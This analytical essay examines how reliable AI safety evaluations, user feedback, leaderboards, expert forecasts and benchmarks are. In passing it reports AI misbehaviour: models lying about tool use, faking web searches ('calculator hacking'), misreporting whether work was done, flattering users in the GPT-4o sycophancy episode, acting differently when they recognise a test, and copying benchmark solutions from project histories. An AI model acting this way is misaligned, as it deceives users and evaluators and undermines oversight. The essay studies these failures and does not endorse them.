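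Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about tool use. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, then ran the same grader on real conversations with the released model and compared the two rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. For the latest, GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but they had updated the method after the model came out.

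They compared the method with "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, which OpenAI uses in its system cards. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the new method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. Challenging Prompts did so in 7 of 13, about as good as chance. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the result casts some doubt on a test that people use to judge whether one model is safer than the next. Prompts chosen because they made an old model misbehave may be a poor guide to how a new model responds to ordinary ones.

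The researchers had predicted that their simulation would forecast rates of misbehaviour better than simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model, but they found no support for this. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 types of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, and its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The researchers emphasise that it was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But an assumption of no change will do badly on cases selected because they changed, and nobody can select those cases before the release. The headline correlation between forecast and actual rates, 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, also needs careful interpretation, because some types of misbehaviour are consistently far more common than others, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

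The largest error was over "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between their test set-up and the live product, and say they have since fixed the one they suspect mattered most. They calculate that without those differences, their worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Most AI evaluators lack this kind of feedback. The researchers learned how far off they had been, and probably why, soon enough to change the method before the next release.

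The researchers also asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test. It classified at least 98.9% of the conversations from each traditional test they tried as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use and 5.1% of the simulated ones. This gives the simulation a considerable advantage if models behave better when they recognise a test.

Models that act on a computer are harder to simulate, because running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. The researchers instead had a second model simulate the computer's responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the second model had access to the original session, the code and past responses, a judging model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without that access, the rate was 11.6%.

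The study checks forecasts against a grader's labels, though, not against actual harm. If the grader misses a clever deception before the release, it will probably miss it afterwards too, and the forecast will look accurate. The sample also left out business customers, outside software that connects to the models, temporary chats and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data. A careful criminal would presumably be in one of those groups. Simulations are also likely to miss very rare events. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

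Sheahan and Carroll tested whether an outsider could do the same by trying the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that volunteers had with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with the rates in actual use. For the three most recent models, the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. That is accurate enough to tell common problems from rare ones, even though the conversations were two or three years old. The errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour connected with longer tasks and tools, such as misreporting whether the work was done. Such uses are growing, and the old conversations contain very few of them.

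Sheahan and Carroll also had a model grade replies from 15 models built by four companies. Eleven of these also had scores on Petri, Anthropic's test for serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. One explanation they offer is that ordinary conversations reveal something about high-stakes behaviour too. Another is that both tests mostly measure common faults, such as making things up, and that Petri doesn't isolate the serious ones. They don't know which is right. More tests of this kind can't settle the question, because two tests can agree perfectly and both be wrong about what happens in use. The researchers could measure how far off the WildChat predictions were only by using OpenAI's private data. An outside evaluator can now make such predictions, but still needs the developer to check them.

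### Does the market do better?

The obvious alternative is to trust market-tested expertise, meaning expertise whose results paying customers use, where those customers can see failures and go elsewhere. The case for it is strong where it applies, because customers try a product millions of times, in more ways than any tester would think of, and have no reason to soften their complaints. A company that ignores them loses money whether or not it agrees with them.

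Whether customers can see the failures depends on what they are buying. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer use clothes as an example of a search good, which shoppers can judge by inspecting it before they buy, and wine as an example of an experience good, which they can judge only after trying it. The economist Phillip Nelson introduced these two categories in 1970. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. A typical credence good comes from an expert who both diagnoses a problem and sells the solution.

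*Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives two examples that apply to AI evaluation. New brake shoes work the same whether or not the old ones were faulty, so success after a treatment doesn't show that the treatment was needed. A wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so failure after a clean bill of health doesn't show that the expert was careless. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the customer's worry remains after the repair is done and paid for. In AI evaluation, a model that causes no harm may have unnecessary safeguards, and a model that caused harm after an update may have deserved its pass.

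The same expert can sell both experience goods and credence goods. A roofer who stops a leak sells an experience good, because the owner will find out whether the repair worked when it rains. A roofer who says the whole roof needs replacing sells a credence good, because the owner can't easily tell, even afterwards, whether it did. When an AI evaluator shows a developer how to get past a filter, the developer can repeat the steps to check, as with a bug-bounty report. When an evaluator reports finding no danger, readers have to take the report on trust. Competition for customers would therefore give evaluators feedback on the flaws they demonstrate, but hardly any on their findings of no danger.

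Users can judge only some aspects of an AI model's work. They can tell whether a program it wrote runs, but usually not whether it contains a security hole. They can tell whether medical advice is clear and kind, but often not whether it is correct. Market feedback also reflects only what happens to customers, so if a model helps a criminal, it reflects the criminal's satisfaction but not the harm to victims.

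### An update that users liked

OpenAI learned in April 2025 that user satisfaction can be misleading. It had prepared an update to GPT-4o that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI later said that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept the model from being sycophantic, or flattering users and telling them what they wanted to hear.

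OpenAI put the update through its usual review before launch. The automated tests looked good, and the small share of users who received the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on live customers, seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style. None of them explicitly named sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it, although its researchers had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update.

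OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the old version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first notice about the problem, attributed it to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

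OpenAI's A/B test is a good counterexample to the view that paying customers will correct an expert's mistakes. The test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. People tend to enjoy agreement, at least at first, so the test rewarded excessive agreement, the fault it should have caught. Testing ten times as many users would have made the result more precise without correcting this bias. OpenAI had also used users' approval to train the model, so the test partly measured whether the model had learned to win approval.

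The episode supports the experts only modestly, however. They noticed something that the metrics missed, but they didn't identify it, and we can't infer from one good hunch how often such hunches are right. OpenAI's account gives no count of the launches that testers disliked but that turned out well. The market's defenders can also point out that wide use exposed the problem within three days, when every internal review had failed to. OpenAI was watching user feedback, among other signals, that weekend.

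OpenAI could correct the mistake quickly because the behaviour was common enough to show up in two days of monitoring, people could recognise it by reading the model's responses, and the update could be rolled back. OpenAI also held the data and ran the tests itself, so the people who could change its testing method learned of the mistake. They added sycophancy to the launch tests and promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when the A/B results were good. An outside evaluator who had passed a model with a rare and hidden fault would have had none of these advantages.

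### A ranking by popular vote

Users' votes also produce the best-known ranking of chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, which began as an academic project in 2023, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry turns the votes into scores. On the scale that chess players also use, the chance that model A beats model B is

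1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where A and B are their scores. A lead of 17 points means winning about 52% of the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that a few companies had privately tested many versions of a model on the site before choosing which to release. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. The one it published ranked second, according to the paper's conference abstract, which does not name the company.

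Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if all the versions are equally good, because each score includes some luck and the highest tends to be a lucky one. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of a model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about ±20 points, which suggests a typical random error of about 10 points. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

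Arena, the organisation that runs the site, disputed much of this. It argued, correctly, that the two copies' scores were within the normal margin of error, but a company can exploit that error by choosing the best of several scores. Its better argument is that the advantage from a lucky score shrinks after release, because new visitors keep voting and their votes don't favour a model for having been lucky earlier. Arena estimated the remaining advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero. It also noted that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation themselves. Their paper also gives inconsistent figures for the simulated effect. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20.

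The inflation from luck was probably small and temporary, but the advantage from choosing among versions that really differ doesn't wear off. Arena regards this selection as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. But "best" here means best at winning votes on Arena, and a company that tries 27 versions will find one that suits those voters particularly well. The software blogger Simon Willison complained that Arena's early replies didn't address the point he found most interesting, that companies could hide the scores of all the versions they didn't publish.

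Both sides had something at stake. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its models and believed the site showed them too rarely, while Arena's standing depends on the ranking it publishes. They also disagreed about whether access to private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues reported that no academic laboratory had tested a model privately in the first three months of 2025, and concluded that only some developers knew they could do so. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone.

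Private tests give a company data as well as scores. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with freely available weights shared about 30%. To measure the data's value, the researchers trained a model on varying amounts of it. Raising the share of Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of people. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but it doesn't explain why other tasks benefited so little, as one would expect if the model had learned the taste of the site's visitors.

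*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such rankings seem to measure how persuasive an answer is to a typical user, not how well a model performs over a long task with real consequences. This is plausible because visitors vote straight after reading, before they could have followed the advice or used the code for a month. They therefore treat the answer as a search good even when it is an experience or credence good. Arena has since promised that if a company tested more than ten versions at the same time, it will label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in. This addresses the effect of luck on the score, but the new voters will judge answers in the same way as the old ones.

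## How accurate have expert forecasts about AI been?

AI evaluators rarely find out whether their verdicts were right, but some forecasts by AI experts can now be compared with what happened. This comparison is the most direct check available on expert judgement about AI.

Many of these forecasts come from surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, ran the study of political experts described earlier. The institute usually questions specialists alongside "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate forecasts.

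### Test scores that experts expected after 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The institute asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how their answers would change if AI models gained particular capabilities. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems with virology experiments.

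According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected models to reach that level after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then compared models with virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, only months after the survey. The median forecast was more than five years too late, even though the test was in the experts' own field. The institute thinks models had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. The finding covers only these two of the thirteen capabilities in the survey.

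Nobody can check the risk estimates in the same way. If the true risk is 0.3%, there is a 99.7% chance that 2028 will pass without such an epidemic. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 98.5%, so a year without one would fit both estimates. By the rule of three, it would take 200 years without such an epidemic to show that a constant annual risk was below 1.5%. The experts misjudged when AI would reach the score, but they could still be right about how much danger it brings.

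### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether language models help beginners do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with minimal laboratory experience who took part in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

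Over eight weeks, the participants, 77 with language models and 76 without, worked alone on tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions for reaching them, and could try as often as they liked. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%).

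Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were in (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table gives the median forecasts and the success rates that Active Site had assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

| | Success with internet only | Success with language models too | Second rate ÷ first |
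|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Active Site's planning | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

If the true rate for people with language models had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 would be expected to finish, and the chance of four or fewer finishing would be roughly one in a million. The evidence against the 12% forecast for the other group is weaker. At that rate, about nine people would be expected to finish, and five or fewer would do so about one time in ten.

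The superforecasters came closest on both rates, but the evidence that they were better than the specialists is weak. The p-value is 0.065 for the difference between the virologists' forecasts for people with language models and everyone else's, and 0.239 for the difference between the superforecasters' forecasts and the specialists'. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples, which is suggestive but far from conclusive.

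The ranking also depends on which forecast is scored. The virologists badly overestimated what novices could do, but they expected language models to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected them to double it. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all the tasks, and estimated that language models made people 1.3 times as likely to complete the core sequence, with a 95% range from 0.7 to 2.35. The virologists' medians imply almost exactly that ratio, and even the 2.3 implied by the whole group's medians falls inside the range. So the trial shows that forecasters were wrong about how many novices would succeed, but not how wrong they were about the factor by which models improve a novice's chances.

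The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also found signs that the models helped with parts of the work. People with language models did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, p = 0.059), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

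Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. They also predicted the result of a repeat trial in 2026 with newer models. The median prediction was that 7% of people with language models would succeed, and the middle half of the answers ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a trial group of 77, exactly five people would have to succeed for the result to fall in that range. The forecasters had overestimated the first result, and their new predictions clustered near it even though it came from a single small trial.

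### Developers who felt faster

METR's first trial of AI coding tools found a bigger gap between forecast and outcome. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. METR paid them $150 an hour.

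Developers in a study by Becker and colleagues expected AI to cut their time on tasks by 24%. The researchers also offered 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast, and the two groups predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% range from 2% to 39% longer.

After the study, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They had used the tools on real work for hours without noticing that they were slower. A developer does each task only once, so they never see how long the same task takes both with and without AI. They were much better at forecasting how long individual tasks would take, which they do get feedback on from their work. Those forecasts had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI.

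Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from the slowdown. They found evidence that it was partly due to the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and the size of those projects, which averaged over a million lines of code. Someone writing a small program from scratch might have saved a lot of time with the same tools.

The result also went out of date quickly. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (between 38% less and 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (between 15% less and 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because the developers who liked AI most were reluctant to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

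Withholding tasks can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest, saving 25% overall. If the developer submits only the five that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will measure no saving. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. METR believes, from talking to the participants, that developers were gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much more.

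METR researcher Thomas Kwa goes further. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher there could accomplish. Some of his colleagues disagree. His estimate assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Developers in METR's first trial wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI and still took longer to finish, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. But it doesn't have to hold exactly for his conclusion to follow, and agents have improved a great deal since early 2025. The economists and machine-learning experts were wrong about the tools they were asked about, but a saving of 38% may have been a reasonable forecast for tools that came a year later.

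### Two benchmark forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer forecasts of test scores come from a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others. In its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed on 20 December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, nearly five years ahead of the forecast. The institute reports that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

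The miss looks smaller when counted in problems solved. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the set GPT-5.2 attempted had only 15 problems, of which it solved five. A score of 14% would have meant solving two. A model that solves five of 15 could have a true success rate from about 12% to 62%, so the forecast for 2026 may not have been far off as an estimate of skill. But the institute had asked for the best score that any model would achieve, and that score counts even if it was partly luck.

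The panel may also have been too cautious about METR's time horizon, a measure based on how long human experts take to do the tasks that a model can complete. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of how long a software task a model would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was below both forecasts, but in under three weeks the measure had risen by most of the increase that the panel expected by the end of the year.

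### Could one mistake explain both errors?

Experts expected test scores to rise more slowly than they did and, in both trials, expected more practical benefit than the researchers measured. Both errors could come from treating a test score as a measure of usefulness, even though one was an underestimate and the other an overestimate.

Suppose models score 80 out of 100 on tests and 20 out of 100 in practical use. A forecaster who assumes that one number describes both, and predicts 50, will be 30 points too low on tests and 30 points too high on practical use, even with no bias for or against AI.

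The assumption works fairly well for people. Someone who can answer hard questions about failed virology experiments has usually spent years in a laboratory, so the score is also evidence of skills that the test didn't cover. A language model can give the same answers without being able to show a beginner what healthy cells look like or notice that the beginner has picked up the wrong bottle. Hong and colleagues also point out that experts write the questions in biology benchmarks, using technical terms, while a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer.

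The first biorisk survey gives some evidence that experts reason this way, since the median expert thought that a high score on one written test would go with a fivefold rise in the risk of an epidemic. By the time of the Active Site survey, o3 had achieved that score, yet the median respondent still put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, the same as the baseline in the first survey. The comparison is rough, because the surveys had different groups of respondents and the second question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. Some respondents in the second survey may not have known about o3's result. It is also possible that people who hear of a future model that "matches top virologists" imagine something much more capable than the model that eventually does so.

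The same mistake could explain the forecasts for METR's trial. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which AI sped up coding by 21% and 56%, and the economists' and machine-learning experts' forecasts fall between those figures. The earlier experiments used artificial tasks, such as writing a basic web server. If the experts relied on results like these, they too used performance on artificial tasks to predict performance on a large, old project.

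Some other errors are hard to blame on benchmarks. The developers had their own experience to go on, yet they were wrong even about work they had just finished. In the laboratory trial, the virologists predicted that 30% of novices would succeed with the internet alone. That forecast didn't involve a language model, so the virologists must have overrated the novices or underrated the difficulty of the work.

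Hong and colleagues mention that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments generally, so the overestimates in both AI trials may have little to do with AI. This tendency would explain why forecasters overestimated the practical benefits, but not why they underestimated the test scores.

Benchmarks and trials also measure different things. A benchmark forecast is usually about the best score by any model, often after developers have worked hard to raise it. The trials measured how ordinary users did on average with the tools they had. For example, 40% of the novices with language models never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. A forecaster who imagines a typical model and a skilled user will guess too low on the benchmark and too high in the trial, even if they don't confuse scores with usefulness.

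Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking the same people to forecast both a test score and the result of a trial of the same model. If one mistake causes both errors, the people who expect the highest scores should also expect the most practical benefit, and telling them about a high score should raise their forecasts of benefit too much. The four cases can't show whether this happens because different people answered different questions.

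There are also too few cases to be confident of a pattern. Only two studies measured practical benefit, and if forecasters were equally likely to guess too high or too low, both forecasts would be too high one time in four. Both studies used models from the first eight months of 2025, and one involved just 16 developers. There are more missed benchmark forecasts, but they aren't independent, because the same improvements in models raised scores on many tests at once.

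If the pattern is real, evaluators who expect dangerous scores to arrive after 2030 will prepare too late, and those who treat a high score as proof of danger will raise false alarms. But it would also be risky to correct for the pattern by citing Hong and colleagues' trial as evidence that language models don't help novices. The trial would more likely than not have missed a doubling of the odds, and Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

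Most of the forecasters were virologists, economists, machine-learning researchers and generalists predicting the results of other people's studies, rather than professional evaluators. The closest thing to an evaluator's forecast is Active Site's planning assumption that 40.4% of the novices with language models would complete the core tasks. Although Active Site had consulted experts and run pilot tests, the assumption was nearly eight times the actual rate. A planning assumption isn't quite a forecast, since researchers may choose an effect large enough for their trial to detect, but this one was no more accurate than the virologists' guess.

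## What has gone wrong in AI tests, and how was it found?

Comparing a forecast with a test score makes sense only if the score is correct. In 2026 the makers of several leading AI tests announced that the tests contained serious errors, and two developers disclosed that their tests had led to attacks on real organisations.

### Questions that reject right answers

SWE-bench, a test of programming ability released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 public software projects. A model gets a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and has to fix the fault. The model gets credit only if its fix passes all of the hidden tests, which the project's programmers wrote for their own repair.

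Some of the problems in SWE-bench were unfair, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. It published these in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, and developers began quoting scores on it when they released models.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that the review had missed many faults. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were causing the remaining failures. It took 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation",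 so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three. The remaining seven had various other faults.

If all 82 problems reject correct solutions, an honest programmer who never makes a mistake would score

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

This ceiling is approximate. A programmer who knows a project's conventions might guess the name that the tests require, and one who solved a quarter of the 82 problems this way would score 87.7%. The true ceiling could also be lower than 83.6%, because OpenAI audited only 138 of the 500 problems. Some of the other 362 may have unfair tests that o3 passed by luck or from memory.

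A score above 84% therefore needs explaining, though it doesn't prove that a model cheated. To reach 90%, a model would have to pass at least 32 of the 82 faulty problems. One possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the problems or their solutions during training. Both are public, and developers train on public code. OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one case the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months.

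OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. All three could reproduce details of some problem descriptions or fixes, sometimes word for word. OpenAI published examples but not how often each model did this, so outsiders can't correct the scores for memorization. OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and advised other developers to use a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

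OpenAI withdrew that advice less than five months later. It had checked Pro for contamination and found less of it, but Pro also drew its problems from the history of software projects and had the same kinds of unfair test. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of Pro's 731 public problems, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 problems as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers, five to a problem, judged 249 of them broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the test's problems were broken.

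The 249 broken problems can't all have been impossible. If they had all rejected every correct solution, nobody could honestly have scored above 65.9%. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 105 of them. Some were too easy, because their tests covered so little that an incomplete repair would pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in about 69 problems, or 9.4% of the whole test. Even if the model passed all of those, it must have passed at least 36 other broken problems by guessing what the tests checked for, remembering the repair or copying it.

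Models often copied existing solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the repair in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor blocked access to the records and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Looked-up repairs had made up about 55 of the original 87 points, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could apparently solve about three quarters of those problems without looking up the repair.

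### An answer key that few people can check

Memorised answers are less of a problem for FrontierMath, because Epoch AI keeps nearly all of its problems private. But few people can check the answers, and checking is slow, because a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days.

The error rate in FrontierMath looked low at first. Epoch AI had experts review a random sample of the problems a second time, and they found errors in about 1 in 20. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Epoch gave its original estimate as 7% and assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked the flags, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 on 12 June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4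 (v2)*. These 147 problems were 42% of the original 350. Epoch had completed the main set in February 2025 and the hardest 50 problems that June, according to systems-analysis.ru, so the errors had lasted for a year or more.

A random sample gives a sound estimate of an error rate only if the reviewers can recognise errors. If the sample was typical of the whole set, the second reviewers caught about one error in eight.

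The errors also weaken a conclusion that Epoch drew in October 2025. Across 127 runs on the main set, various models had together solved 165 of the 290 private problems at least once, and Epoch estimated that the total would stay below 70% even with unlimited runs. As a check, it had GPT-5 try ten of the unsolved problems 100 more times each, and GPT-5 solved none of them. But models also appear to fail a problem when its answer key is wrong. The runs left 125 problems unsolved, and Epoch later corrected or removed 128 problems in the main set. The two groups may not contain the same problems, but errors probably account for many of the failures, since a model is unlikely to match a wrong answer by chance when that answer is a large number or a complicated expression.

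Correcting the FrontierMath test raised all models' scores but changed their ranking little, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The faulty version would have served a buyer choosing between two models almost as well, but it would have led an official to underestimate how much mathematics AI could do.

### Tests of the wrong thing

A test with correct answers can still lack construct validity, which means it doesn't measure the ability it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) systematically reviewed how 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences handle this problem. It warns that a high score may be irrelevant or misleading when a benchmark's tasks are only weakly linked to that ability, and it offers benchmark makers a checklist of better practices. Such faults aren't found and fixed on a particular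 date. A wrong answer stands out once a strong solver disagrees with it, but a test of the wrong ability can produce consistent scores for years.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts psychologists' two standard checks for construct validity to 56 AI benchmarks. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability agree with each other, and discriminant validity means that they agree less with tests of other abilities. A correlation of 0.9 between two reasoning tests is evidence of convergence, but if each also has a correlation of 0.9 with a test of general knowledge, all three may measure the same thing. The near-perfect match between rankings that Sheahan and Carroll found was evidence of convergence only.

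These checks are harder to apply to AI models than to people. New models tend to be better than old ones at nearly everything, so even scores on tests of different abilities will correlate when researchers compare models released over several years. Comparing only models of the same age would help, but that would leave far fewer models to compare.

The most prominent dispute about validity concerns METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, because the tasks are artificial and METR timed a small, biased sample of people.

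METR had already acknowledged much of the complaint about the tasks. A computer can score all of them, none involves working with others, and few penalize mistakes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that models do substantially worse when they are scored on the overall quality of their work instead of only on what a program can check. METR also thinks experts would probably finish the tasks faster than the human times it measured, because the people it hired were skilled but new to the task.

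In November 2026, METR published new measurements that addressed part of the criticism. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that those capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. The new tasks included longer and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results support Witkin's doubts about applying the old measure to work that calls for judgement, but not his stronger claim that the measure reveals almost nothing, because models also kept improving quickly on tasks that a computer can check.

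### Readings that depend on the method

Even people who accept what METR measures may disagree about a model's score. METR estimates the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person *t* hours as

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. METR chooses the values of *h* and β that best fit the model's results on about 230 tasks.

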